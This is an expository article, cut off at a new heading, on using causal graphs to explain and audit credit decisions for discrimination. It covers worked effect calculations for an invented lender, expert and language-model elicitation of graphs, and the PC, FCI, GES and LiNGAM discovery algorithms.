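# Causal graphs as explanations of credit decisions: how they are made and how far to trust them

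## What a causal graph of a credit decision shows

A credit model is a function that takes an applicant's attributes, such as income, length of credit history and the size of the loan, and returns a score or an approve/reject decision. Lenders train it on the records of earlier applicants. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) reports that machine-learning models are now used in mortgage underwriting, credit cards, car loans and small-business finance in the United States, at both global banks and community credit unions. Rejected applicants often want to know why. Regulators may want to know whether a protected attribute played a part. A protected attribute is one, such as sex, race, age or citizenship, on the basis of which the law or the analyst restricts unequal treatment.

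A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes stand for attributes and the loan decision, and whose arrows stand for claims of cause and effect. An arrow from credit history to income represents the claim that changing an applicant's credit history would change their income if the other variables in the diagram were held fixed. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable can be among its own causes.

Diagrams like these go back to 1921, when the geneticist Sewall Wright devised rules for reading correlations off them. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, set out to revive his method. The diagrams came to lending much later, through fairness interfaces, which are programs for finding unequal treatment in a dataset or a model. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, reviewed five of these interfaces and described a causal graph as the main feature of one, Silva, from 2020.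 They then held workshops with a bank in Italy in September and November 2020, where six of its loan officers and six of its data scientists discussed 1,000 real applications and some early designs. The workshops led to FairHIL, another interface built around a causal graph.

### An invented lender

The definitions are easier to hold on to with numbers attached. Take a lender that does not exist and whose every figure is made up. It records each applicant's citizenship A (1 for a national, 0 for anyone else), years of credit history H, and monthly income I in hundreds of euros. Its credit model turns these records into a score S. Three equations describe everything:

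- H = 4 + 3A + noise (normal, variance 4)
- I = 20 + 2A + 0.5H + noise (normal, variance 3)
- S = 10 + 2H + I

The equations for H and I are structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise for everything the lender did not record. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, stresses that the equals sign in such equations works in only one direction, like an assignment. Under the second equation, an extra year of credit history raises income by 50 euros a month on average, but it does not follow that a pay rise would lengthen a credit history.

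The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left, labelled with the coefficient from the equation.

| Arrow | Number on it | What the arrow describes |
|---|---|---|
| citizenship → history | 3 | applicants' lives |
| citizenship → income | 2 | applicants' lives |
| history → income | 0.5 | applicants' lives |
| history → score | 2 | the credit model |
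| income → score | 1 | the credit model |

There is no arrow from citizenship to the score, because the model does not take citizenship as an input. But there are causal paths from citizenship to the score, which are chains of arrows that all point the same way. One runs through history, which is a mediator, a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. Pearl's 2013 note gives an example with the same structure, in which gender affects earnings partly through qualifications.

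A hidden common cause is an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones and so makes them correlated. Family wealth might be one, if children of richer parents open accounts earlier and get better-paid jobs. The invented lender has no hidden common causes, because its noise terms are independent of one another. Real lenders can't assume this. Rajamanickam lists inherited wealth, school quality, wage discrimination by employers and neighbourhood disinvestment as factors that no loan file contains but that may affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision.

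An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow that points into the variable and keeping the rest. If a scheme gave all applicants seven years of credit history, citizenship would stop influencing history, but history would still influence income and the score. The total effect of a variable is the change in the outcome when an intervention sets that variable to a new value and everything downstream responds. In a linear system like this one, Pearl's rule for calculating it is to multiply the numbers along each path from cause to outcome, then add the products.

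Now the averages. Non-nationals have 4 years of history and an income of 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 22, which gives an average score of 10 + 8 + 22 = 40. Nationals have 7 years and an income of 25.5, which gives 10 + 14 + 25.5 = 49.5. So the groups stand 9.5 points apart under a model that does not use citizenship at all. The gap arrives along three paths:

- citizenship → history → score: 3 × 2 = 6
- citizenship → history → income → score: 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
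- citizenship → income → score: 2 × 1 = 2

History therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 9.5 points. Six of these can be read from the model's formula, and the other 1.5 come from history's effect on income, which the formula does not include.

In this example, the gap between the groups equals the total effect of citizenship only because nothing in the example influences citizenship. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) gives a hiring example where the two differ. Educational background influences both an applicant's religious belief and the hiring decision, so believers and non-believers are hired at different rates even though religious belief has no effect on who gets the job.

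Multiplying the coefficients along a path also depends on the equations being linear. Pearl calls the underlying assumption effect homogeneity, meaning that an additional year of history has the same effect for everyone, whatever their income. A model made of many decision trees violates this assumption, and so does a cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no. The paths stay the same in those cases, but the calculations along them need more careful definitions. Quantities that are equal in the linear case, such as the two usual versions of the indirect effect that Chiappa and Isaac compare, can then differ.

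### How it differs from a correlation chart and an importance list

Most people who have seen an explanation of a credit model have seen something other than a causal graph: a chart of which attributes move together, or a ranking of the features that matter most to the prediction. All of these can look alike on a screen, with attributes, thick and thin lines, big and small marks. For the invented lender they give quite different numbers. (The correlations depend on the mix of applicants; the table assumes that half are nationals.)

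| Attribute | Correlation with the score | Score change if only the model's input rises by 1 | Total effect on the score if the attribute itself rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 0.67 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Credit history (years) | 0.96 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Income (hundreds of euros) | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation doesn't show which variable affects the other. Within either citizenship group, history and income have a correlation of 0.5, whichever comes first. Correlations also mix the effect of a variable with the effects of whatever accompanies it. Across all the lender's applicants, the best-fitting line has the score rising by 2.74 points for each additional year of history. Giving a person one more year, which is an intervention rather than an observation, would raise the score by only 2.5 points on average. The other 0.24 comes from citizenship, because people with longer histories are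 more often nationals, and nationals in the example earn more for reasons unrelated to their history.

An importance list measures how much the model's output depends on each input. For a linear model, the simplest such list is the model's coefficients, shown in the middle column of the table, where citizenship's coefficient is exactly zero. That zero correctly describes the formula but is a poor guide to what citizenship does. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the same pattern on small simulated systems in *FADO*. They trained a standard tree-based predictor and ranked its features with TreeSHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Where one variable influenced the outcome entirely through a mediator, TreeSHAP gave that variable a low importance, although intervening on it would have changed the outcome a great deal.

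The opposite error is also possible. In another of their systems, a feature that was a consequence of the outcome got a high importance, even though changing it would not have changed the outcome. A lending example would be a warning flag that a bank puts on an account after a missed payment. The flag predicts default very well, but removing it does not help the borrower repay. If the bank feeds the flag to its credit model, however, the flag is a cause of the score, even though it is only a symptom of the borrower's difficulties. Whether to draw the arrow therefore depends on whether the graph describes the model or the borrower.

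### Applicants, past decisions, or the model

A causal graph in a credit setting may describe how applicants come to have their attributes. *Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023) presents one for a synthetic credit-scoring case. The nodes with arrows straight to default include income, savings, education, type of job, length of employment and ethnicity. Age, gender, marital status and number of children influence default only through other variables. Address has no effect on default but is included because it can stand in for ethnicity. The graph also has five hidden common causes. Its last node, default, represents the borrower's failure to repay.

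A causal graph may instead describe how a lender made its past decisions. Rajamanickam's graph of American mortgage applications ends in the lender's decision to deny a loan. In the graph, race influences debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score, which in turn influence denial. Another arrow runs directly from race to denial and represents possible discrimination that would remain even if applicants' finances were equal. The census tract, type of loan and type of lender are upstream of all these variables, and the hidden common causes influence both the finances and the decision.

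Both kinds are graphs of the data, since they show how the rows in a lender's files came about. The difference between their final nodes still matters, because a model trained on repayment predicts whether borrowers will repay, while a model trained on past approvals imitates loan officers, including their mistakes.

Another kind of graph, the graph of the model, shows how the trained function's inputs determine its output. Every input the model uses has an arrow straight to the score, and no input has an arrow to any other. For the invented lender, that leaves two arrows, history → score and income → score. A model with 26 inputs would give a star with 26 points, and so would almost any other model with the same inputs, regardless of its quality or fairness. The graph could also include the model's inner workings, such as the layers of a neural network, but those nodes would be steps in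 a calculation, not attributes of an applicant.

The graph is star-shaped because changing one input to a function does not change the others. Raising the history field on the lender's application form from 4 to 7 increases the score by 6 and leaves the income field unchanged. If the applicant really had three more years of credit history, their income would have risen too, and the score would have gone up by 7.5 on average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by using one symbol for a person's true attribute and another for the value entered into the algorithm. They acknowledge that calling the inputs causes of the output seems trivial, but they say it so that readers don't mistake it for a claim about how features influence one another outside the computer.

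Other work on explaining models adopts the star as a working assumption. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats the trained model itself as the causal system and supposes, for simplicity, that any feature can change without the others changing. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) likewise assumes that no feature depends on another, and attributes any correlation between them to unknown outside variables. This assumption lets the method work without any knowledge of how the features are causally related, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what the function does. However, the method cannot then produce an arrow from history to income.

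So an arrow between two attributes describes the world rather than the model, and it stays the same if the model is replaced. For their synthetic case, Karvanen and colleagues trained three models: one with no restriction on its inputs, one that did not use gender and ethnicity directly, and one limited to non-sensitive variables that directly affect default. They used the same diagram of applicants for all three.

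The confusion is common because explanation software describes the model, while its users usually want to know about people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) discusses a loan decision in which LIME, a tool that approximates a model near a single prediction, marks age as important. This result does not show whether age affects creditworthiness, stands in for another variable, or reflects bias in past decisions. It may not even mean that age predicts default, since the model may be using age just to correct other inputs that vary with it.

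An analyst can join the two graphs, as the table of five arrows above does. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which facts about the world cause the recorded features, and those features cause the model's prediction. Without the join, an analyst could not trace 9.5 points from citizenship to a score that does not use citizenship. The joined graph needs labels, however, to show which arrows describe the world and which describe the model. One of the bank's data scientists, looking at an early FairHIL screen of accepted and rejected loans, said, "I don't know if it's the model or the original".

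Some arrows between attributes fall outside this division. A debt-to-income ratio contains income by definition, so the arrow from income to the ratio represents arithmetic, and no fact about borrowers could disprove it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) forces arrows of this type into its graph before applying any algorithm to the data. Nakao and colleagues used files that included the bank's own credit score. An arrow into that score describes a calculation by the bank, even though the score is listed among the applicant's attributes.

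The arrow from history to income is open to dispute, as causal arrows usually are. It holds for the invented lender because the equations include it. Someone with only the lender's records could not tell its direction, because an arrow from income to history would fit them equally well.

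## Drawing the graph from what people know

When the records don't show which way an arrow should point, someone has to determine its direction from another source. Elicitation means building the graph, or setting limits on it, using people's knowledge or documents. An analyst can do much of this before consulting an expert.

### Variables, time tiers and fixed arrows

The first step is to list the variables and define each one precisely enough that two people would picture the same change in it. "Income" might mean last month's pay or the average of the past three years, and those have different causes. The list should also include unrecorded variables such as family wealth, because leaving one out implies that it affects at most one of the others. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper about a software library for causal analysis, reports that experts often struggle to decide which factors to include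 and what level of detail is sensible.

The next step is to group the variables into time tiers by when their values became fixed. Nothing in a later tier can cause anything in an earlier one.

| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | date of birth, sex, citizenship at birth |
| 2 | education, first bank account, job, income, existing debts |
| 3 | amount, purpose and length of the loan requested |
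| 4 | the lender's decision |
| 5 | repayment or default |

Tiers greatly reduce the number of questions experts need to answer. A file with 26 attributes has 325 pairs, and for each pair an expert would have to say which attribute causes the other, if either does. If the first three tiers hold 6, 15 and 5 attributes, 195 of the pairs span two tiers, and the tiers already fix the direction of any arrow between them. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025), which asks experts for a probability on each possible arrow, calls a complete set of questions infeasible even for graphs of moderate size. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, compare questions about single arrows with questions about which of two variables lies further upstream. Upstream questions cover more of the graph and are less affected by experts'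 mistakes, but the answers don't show which arrows exist.

A variable's tier depends on the date of its value, not on its name. "Citizenship" safely belongs in the first tier only if it means citizenship at birth. Several countries ask for proof of a steady income before naturalising anyone, so for some applicants employment came first and helped to cause the citizenship recorded on the form.

The analyst can then forbid or force some arrows. In its graph of American mortgages, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* allows arrows from gender to every other attribute but forbids any arrow into gender. It also forces some arrows, including one from the unpaid balance to the loan-to-value ratio. Forced arrows of this kind rule out others, because if income and debt completely determine the debt-to-income ratio, no other attribute can have a direct arrow to it.

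Rules based on common sense are less reliable than rules based on arithmetic. Russo and Toni (2022), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, wrote common-sense rules for a public dataset that records whether Americans earn more than $50,000. Under these rules, no other column could cause race, sex, age or native country, and earning more than $50,000 could not cause anything. They admit that some of the rules are easy to refute, since a high income can lead to capital gains.

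### Whom to ask

People have to judge the remaining pairs. No one person has to know the whole graph, because each variable's direct causes can be considered separately. *Causal Modeling* (2013) bases its argument for causal models on this modularity, which lets several experts each supply the part about the one process they understand.

Loan officers know how past decisions were made, including exceptions that no manual mentions. They know about applicants' lives mostly from files, so they largely remember which attributes go together. Credit policy documents give the cut-offs, the formulas for the ratios and the order of the checks, but they describe how the lender intended to decide. Data scientists know which columns the software computes from others, when each column was recorded and which ones the credit model uses. But they are rewarded for predicting well, and a symptom such as a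 missed-payment flag predicts as well as a cause.

Applicants can help with the remaining arrows, which connect their own attributes. A newcomer to the country might explain that the bank ignored ten years of accounts held abroad, which is a mechanism for an arrow from citizenship to credit history. But each applicant knows only their own case and can't see how the bank handled the application. The workshops behind FairHIL brought together loan officers and data scientists, who know more about the decision and the model than about the borrowers.

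Some experts confuse correlation with cause, as *DoWhy* also reports, so the wording of questions matters. The confusion is less likely if the question describes an intervention, such as "If a scheme gave this person three more years of credit history and changed nothing else, would their pay change?" Lin and colleagues suggest wording questions this way and repeating some of them to catch inconsistent answers.

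The analyst should question each expert separately. In a small study, Lin and colleagues gave 20 people written descriptions of the eight variables in Asia, a standard teaching diagram about diagnosing chest disease, and asked them to score the cause-and-effect relation between pairs. Some participants gave extreme scores to nearly every pair while others used more of the scale, and the group agreed closely on only some pairs. Confident experts aren't necessarily right, so their answers shouldn't get extra weight for their confidence. Averaging independent answers cancels individual mistakes but not a belief that everyone at the bank shares, which is the best reason to include outsiders.

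Experts can draw different graphs without contradicting each other. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) treats each expert's opinion as a causal model and works out when one model contains at least as much information about a variable as another, so that the two can be merged. For example, if one officer draws citizenship → income and a colleague draws citizenship → type of job → income, the colleague has only added detail, provided the type of job carries the whole effect. If one draws history → income and the other income → history, merging them would create a loop. The analyst should then keep both versions and record each expert's reasons beside the arrow for whoever later has to defend the graph.

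### Why a missing arrow claims more than a drawn one

If the graph includes an arrow, the analyst can estimate the size of the effect from the records, whether it is large or trivial. Leaving an arrow out assumes that the effect is exactly zero, and later estimates will not correct that assumption if it is wrong.

If an expert on the invented lender forgets the arrow from citizenship to income, the analyst fits income to history alone. The number on history → income rises from 0.5 to 0.74, because it now includes part of citizenship's effect on income. (This again assumes that half the applicants are nationals.) The total effect of citizenship on the score falls from 9.5 points to 6 + 3 × 0.74, or 8.22. The graph also loses the only arrow that might represent discrimination by employers. Adding an unnecessary arrow does much less harm. If citizenship had no direct effect on income, the number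 on that arrow would be close to zero.

Lin and colleagues note that each removed arrow implies that two variables are independent once certain others are held fixed, whereas an added arrow implies nothing so definite without further assumptions. Yet experts find it easier to list the causes they know than to rule out the ones they doubt. A blank between two variables may therefore mean that the experts considered an arrow and rejected it, or that nobody thought about the pair. In Russo and Toni's partial graphs, a blank between two variables the expert has covered rules out an arrow, while variables the expert has not covered may have arrows in either direction. A graph drawn on paper can show the same distinction with a third mark for "not discussed".

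### From history to income

The fact that longer histories go with higher pay does not entitle an expert to draw the invented lender's arrow from history to income rather than the reverse. A loan officer's impression from years of files is more evidence of the same kind.

Timing is better evidence of which way an arrow points. Length of credit history is counted from the day the first account opened, and current income can't change that date. This rules out an arrow from current income to history, but it doesn't establish one from history to income. Earlier pay may have affected when the account opened, and people who were well paid then tend to be well paid now, which would make earlier pay a hidden common cause. Age would be another, since older people have had more time to build a history and to get promoted.

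So the expert also needs a mechanism that operates where these applicants live, such as employers who check credit records before hiring, or car loans that let people reach better jobs. A case in which credit histories changed for an outside reason would be even better. Suppose a credit bureau started to count foreign accounts, which lengthened some people's histories overnight. If those people later earned more than similar people whose histories didn't change, that would be good evidence for the arrow.

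Reversing the arrow changes some of the estimated effects. The number on the arrow is still 0.5, and citizenship keeps its total effect. But an extra 100 euros a month would appear to raise the score by 2 points instead of 1, and an extra year of history by 2 instead of 2.5. A rejected applicant advised from the wrong graph would expect a pay rise to help twice as much as it really would.

### A language model as the expert

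Language models can produce plausible causal claims about almost any named variables, so several groups now query one in place of an expert. The obvious way is pair by pair. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, ask for whole graphs instead. Their method, GoT-CD, gives the model the variables' names, a line of description for each and some background on the field. It never shows the model any data. The steps run as follows:

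1. One prompt yields three complete candidate graphs.
2. Ordinary code scores each one: a point per arrow, 3 more if the graph has no loops, 4 off if it has, and deductions for graphs that are very sparse or very dense.
3. The model merges the best two and may use only arrows that one of them contains.
4. The model edits the result, deleting weakly justified arrows and adding any clear omissions.
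5. Code inserts the surviving arrows one at a time, those proposed most often first, and skips any that would close a loop.

They tested it with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on published graphs about Alzheimer's disease (11 variables, 19 arrows) and heart disease in newborns (20 variables, 25 arrows). F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found; 1 is perfect. The error count is the total number of missing, extra and reversed arrows, and it excludes runs that ended with a loop. The figures are averages over five runs.

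| Way of asking | Alzheimer's: F1 | Alzheimer's: errors | Newborns: F1 | Newborns: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair by pair | 0.586 | 17.8 | 0.223 | 111.7 |
| One variable at a time | 0.653 | 13.0 | 0.127 | 37.5 |
| Whole graphs (GoT-CD) | 0.691 | 9.4 | 0.298 | 27.6 |

GoT-CD does best throughout, but with five runs each, none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three methods do poorly on the newborn graph, each making more than the 25 errors that a graph with no edges would have.

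A separate check on the Alzheimer's graph is more worrying for anyone using such a graph to look for discrimination. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score through brain volume, with a total effect of −0.572. All five GoT-CD runs led to the conclusion that sex had no effect, and in four of them the final graph had no arrows out of sex. Much of the error came from the editing step. The merged graph still had at least one arrow out of sex in four runs, and in three of those the model then deleted all such arrows. The equivalent for the invented lender would be a graph in which citizenship has no arrows and the 9.5-point gap has no cause.

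Asking about variables one pair at a time tends to produce the opposite error, adding false arrows. Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, asked GPT-4o about the Asia diagram this way. The model found all eight true arrows and added about eleven false ones.

The main objection is that the model may be repeating its training text. Asia and the newborn graph appear in many publications, so a good score on them may reflect memory. Nagesh and colleagues included the Alzheimer's graph partly because it is less widely reproduced. On a real loan file, a model repeating its training text would give textbook associations, such as newcomers having short credit histories, whether or not they hold for this lender's applicants. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes the strict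 position stated in its title.

A language model's output can be used as a prior, a starting belief that data can correct. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, ask a model five times for required and forbidden arrows and keep only those that appear in all five answers. A required arrow can set the direction of a link that the data already support, but it cannot create a link, and strong statistical evidence overrides it. Because the model may have memorised some answers, they also test the method on random graphs built from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims, and report competitive results there.

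This handles random errors well, but an association that every textbook repeats will appear in all five answers. Data can also correct only some errors. If the language model reversed the invented lender's history → income arrow, the data would not reveal the mistake.

A safer use of a language model may be to ask it what a graph is missing. The three specialists in health and environmental science who tried *CausalChat* (2024), an interactive tool built on a language model, praised it for suggesting common causes and mediators, and one said it prompted experts to consider things they might overlook. Someone who knows the applicants would still decide whether each suggestion belongs in the graph.

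### Expert graphs inside credit models

Allegro Pay, the consumer-credit arm of the Polish shopping site Allegro, has built a graph of this sort for stress tests. In *Connecting the Dots*, Golis describes how his team started from FIBO, a standard vocabulary of financial terms, and added the company's knowledge of online shopping and deferred payment. They grouped 48 raw features under 17 concepts, including default, and joined the concepts with 33 arrows. The grouping cuts the number of pairs to consider from 1,128 to 136, but it is harder to imagine changing a concept that combines several features than changing a single feature.

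The team then used customer records to fill in a probability table for each concept. To run a test, an analyst moves some share of customers into worse states of one concept, and the calculation follows the arrows to get the new probability of default. Golis says an expert's graph is sometimes better than one found by an algorithm, but he lists as a limitation that causal direction is "assumed, not tested". The absence of an arrow between 103 pairs of concepts is also assumed, not tested.

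Others have tried to build the expert's graph into the credit model itself. In *Causal Injection into Neural Networks*, Russo and Toni (2021) used a network that learns to predict the outcome and also each column from the others. Wherever the graph has no arrow from one variable to another, they set the connecting weights in the first layer to zero. On a public set of home-equity credit lines, cutting the arrows from 405 to 66 lowered accuracy only from 0.723 to 0.722. They noted that a complete expert graph is rare and often impractical to build.

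Russo and Toni's 2022 paper therefore accepts partial graphs and adds a loop in which experts inspect the arrows the network has learned, remove the wrong ones and retrain it. On the $50,000 dataset, the learned graph had arrows from income to sex and age. With 20,000 training records, the network scored 0.86 both before and after these arrows were removed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The unconstrained network scored 0.76, and the common-sense rules alone gave 0.77. The gain in accuracy came from an automatic threshold that had dropped the weakest arrows before the correction, while the rules contributed a graph that a person could defend. Russo and Toni played the expert themselves and left trials with real experts for later.

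An arrow in such a network lets the model use one column to predict another. The method guarantees that the model uses only the columns the arrows allow, which is useful to a lender who has to answer for the model, but it can't ensure that the arrows describe the borrowers correctly.

A later paper, *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* (2023), ties the network more closely to the graph by giving it one neuron for each variable, after experts have corrected the arrows. Li and Russo let evidence override an expert's claims, whereas earlier work had enforced a forbidden arrow by fixing a weight at zero. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and uses a separate graph. Its example is a bank's default-risk network with five yes/no features, including high income, negative cash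 flow and having a guarantor. A separate set of structural equations describes how the features influence one another. The method changes some features, holds others at their actual values and lets the rest follow the equations, looking for the smallest set of changes that would bring a high-risk applicant below the cut-off.

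## Learning the graph from applicant data

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph from data with an algorithm. Silva, the fairness interface from 2020, gets its graph this way, and Nakao and colleagues describe the same method for FairHIL, with domain experts checking the result. The method appeals to banks because they have plenty of records and little of their loan officers' time.

The number of possible graphs grows too quickly with the number of variables for an algorithm to try them all. Three variables can form 25 graphs without loops, four can form 543, and ten can form about 4 × 10¹⁸. PC and FCI narrow the field with tests of independence, GES adds and removes arrows one at a time, and NOTEARS turns the search into a smooth optimisation problem. The invented lender's records don't determine which way the arrow between history and income points, so that arrow is a good test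 of each algorithm.

### PC: delete lines, then add arrowheads

PC takes its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain it on four abstract variables, which are easy to turn into a lending case. Suppose that an applicant's region and years in the job are unrelated, that both affect income, and that income affects the size of the loan requested. PC recovers this graph as follows:

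1. Draw a plain line between every pair of variables, six in all.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent. Region and years in the job lose theirs.
3. Delete the line between any two variables that become independent once a third is held fixed. People in some regions request larger loans only because they earn more, so among applicants with equal incomes the link between region and loan size disappears. The same goes for years in the job.
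4. Repeat with two variables held fixed, then three, using only variables that still have a line to one of the pair. Here nothing more goes.
5. Find pairs that have no line between them but share a neighbour. Region and years in the job share income. If income caused either of them, they would be correlated until the test held income fixed. They are independent without that, so both arrows must point into income.
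6. Give any other line a direction if the opposite one would create a loop or contradict an earlier test. An arrow from loan size into income would make region and loan size independent, which they are not, so the arrow runs from income to loan size.

All the arrowheads depend on missing lines, so if every variable has a line to every other, steps 5 and 6 can't add any.

With real records, the analyst has to use a statistical test to judge each independence. For numerical columns, the usual test is of the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after linear fits have removed the influence of the others. The analyst also picks a significance level, and smaller levels tend to give graphs with fewer lines. Because PC runs many tests, Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, treat the level as a tuning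 setting rather than as the chance of a wrong graph.

They also found that PC's output can depend on the order of the columns, because each deletion changes which tests come next. They ran it on 5,361 genes measured in 63 yeast samples, shuffling the columns 25 times. Each run gave roughly 5,000 lines, but only about 1,500 appeared in every run. Their variant, PC-stable, doesn't let deletions affect the choice of tests until the next round. Column order matters much less for a file with a few dozen attributes, but the fix adds little computation.

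PC also relies on two assumptions that records can't confirm. One is that no hidden common causes exist. The other, called faithfulness, is that variables are independent only because of missing arrows and never because two effects cancel. Suppose nationals in the invented example earned 150 euros a month less than non-nationals with the same history, instead of 200 more. Their three extra years of history would bring in 3 × 50 = 150 euros, so both groups would have the same average income. PC would find citizenship and income independent and delete the line between them. At step 5 it would then point both remaining arrows into history, so the graph would show income causing history when history causes income.

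### Two graphs that fit equally well

In the invented lender's data, citizenship, history and income are all correlated with one another, and each pair stays correlated when the third variable is held fixed. PC therefore returns a triangle of lines with no arrowheads. Six graphs match this triangle, one for each possible causal order of the three variables.

These six are equivalent graphs, meaning graphs with different arrows that imply the same conditional independences. Colombo and Maathuis give the rule for recognising them: they have the same lines and the same places where two arrows meet at a variable from neighbours that have no line between them. No independence test can choose among equivalent graphs. The time tiers from the previous section rule out four of the six, since citizenship at birth comes before the other two. That leaves the lender's true equations and these:

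- I = 22 + 3.5A + noise (normal, variance 4)
- H = −7 + 1.25A + 0.5I + noise (normal, variance 3)

Under the rival equations, a non-national has an average income of 22 and an average history of −7 + 11 = 4 years. For a national, the averages are 25.5 and −7 + 1.25 + 12.75 = 7 years. Within each group, both variables have a variance of 4 and their correlation is 0.5. The true equations give the same figures, and for normal variables these figures describe the data completely, so data on more applicants would not help distinguish the two sets of equations.

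### FCI: allowing for hidden common causes

Fast causal inference (FCI) begins with PC's tests but does not assume that the records contain every common cause. In its output, a line with arrowheads at both ends stands for a hidden common cause, and a small circle marks an end where the data do not determine whether there should be an arrowhead.

Family wealth, which the file does not record, can produce a double-headed line between income and history. Suppose it raises both, and neither affects the other. The file has two more columns: the wage level in the applicant's region, which affects only income, and whether the local bank offered student accounts, which affects only history. After the deletions, the remaining lines connect regional wages to income, income to history, and history to student accounts.

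Regional wages and history are independent and share income as a neighbour, so step 5 puts an arrowhead at income on the line from history. Income and student accounts are independent and share history as a neighbour, so step 5 also puts an arrowhead at history on the line from income. The line between income and history now points both ways, which contradicts PC's assumptions. In FCI it means that the two have at least one hidden common cause, which is correct here. FCI puts a circle at the outer end of each outer line, because regional wages, for example, might cause income, share a hidden cause with it, or both.

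FCI could reach this result only because the file had one column that affected income alone and another that affected history alone. With just citizenship, history and income, it would return a triangle with circles at all six edge ends, which does not establish that history and income affect each other. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) says FCI is designed for any number of hidden variables and for files that contain only a selected part of the population. It also proposes a faster version because FCI is slow.

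A lender can rarely claim to have recorded every common cause, so FCI's assumptions suit credit data better than PC's. But the graph FCI produces may be too vague to show to loan officers.

### GES: building the graph by score

Unlike PC, greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no arrows and adds whichever one most improves a score. After each addition, it continues from the whole set of graphs equivalent to the new one, which avoids fixing an arrow's direction too early. When no addition improves the score, it removes arrows one at a time until no removal improves it.

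The score is usually the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which is k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L). Here k is the number of coefficients and other quantities to estimate, n is the number of records, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the records are under the fitted equations. Lower scores are better. With 1,000 records, an extra arrow improves the score only if it reduces −2 × ln(L) by more than ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The k × ln(n) penalty plays the same role as the significance level in PC.

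GES needs nearly the same assumptions as PC, including the absence of hidden common causes. Glymour and colleagues note that with unlimited data the two would arrive at the same set of equivalent graphs. With real data, their results may differ. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran PC, FCI and GES on the public dataset that records whether Americans earn more than $50,000 and got substantially different graphs.

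GES can't determine the direction of the arrow between history and income either. For normal variables, the fit depends on the product of the noise variances. Within one citizenship group, history has a variance of 4 and the part of income it doesn't explain has a variance of 3, so history → income gives 4 × 3 = 12. Income → history also gives 4 × 3 = 12, so the scores tie.

The tie matters for tools that show scores to people. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) is an interactive program for finding and reducing bias in datasets. PC draws the first graph, leaving some lines without a direction, and the user then directs, reverses, adds or deletes arrows. After each change, the program shows how much the BIC rose or fell. Someone who reversed history → income would see no change. The change in BIC can reveal a missing arrow, but the user has to decide the direction of this one from what they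 know about applicants.

### When the noise can settle the arrow

The tie depends on the noise being normal. To see why, replace the normal noise within one citizenship group by noise with the same variances that takes only two values. Histories lie either 2 years above the group's average or 2 years below it, with equal chances. Income still rises by 0.5 for each year of history, and its noise is either +1.73 or −1.73. There are then four equally common kinds of applicant, shown here as distances from the group's averages:

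| History (years) | Income (hundreds of euros) | Error when history predicts income | Error when income predicts history |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2.73 | +1.73 | +0.63 |
| +2 | −0.73 | −1.73 | +2.37 |
| −2 | +0.73 | +1.73 | −2.37 |
| −2 | −2.73 | −1.73 | −0.63 |

When history is used to predict income, the typical error is the same size for everyone, but when income is used to predict history, the errors are small for applicants with very high or very low incomes and large for those near the average. The errors are uncorrelated with the predictor in both cases, so an ordinary regression shows nothing unusual. They are independent of the predictor only in the true direction, from history to income.

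LiNGAM, a family of algorithms for linear systems with non-normal noise, uses this asymmetry. For a pair of variables, it can find the direction of causation if the relation is linear, there is no hidden common cause, and the cause and the noise are not both normal. Curved relations can reveal the direction in a similar way if the analyst has assumed the right kind of curve.

Income is usually skewed, with a long tail of high earners, so the noise condition may well hold in lending. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly normal variables are rare in linear systems, but add that the direction gets harder to detect as the noise gets closer to normal. An analyst who takes logarithms to shorten the long tail may remove the non-normality that LiNGAM relies on. Hidden common causes are a worse problem. If family wealth affects both history and income, the errors may depend on the predictor in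 both directions, and the direction with the smaller dependence may not be the true one. For the lender's arrow, a LiNGAM result would be a useful addition to an expert's mechanism but not a substitute for one.

### NOTEARS and the problem of units

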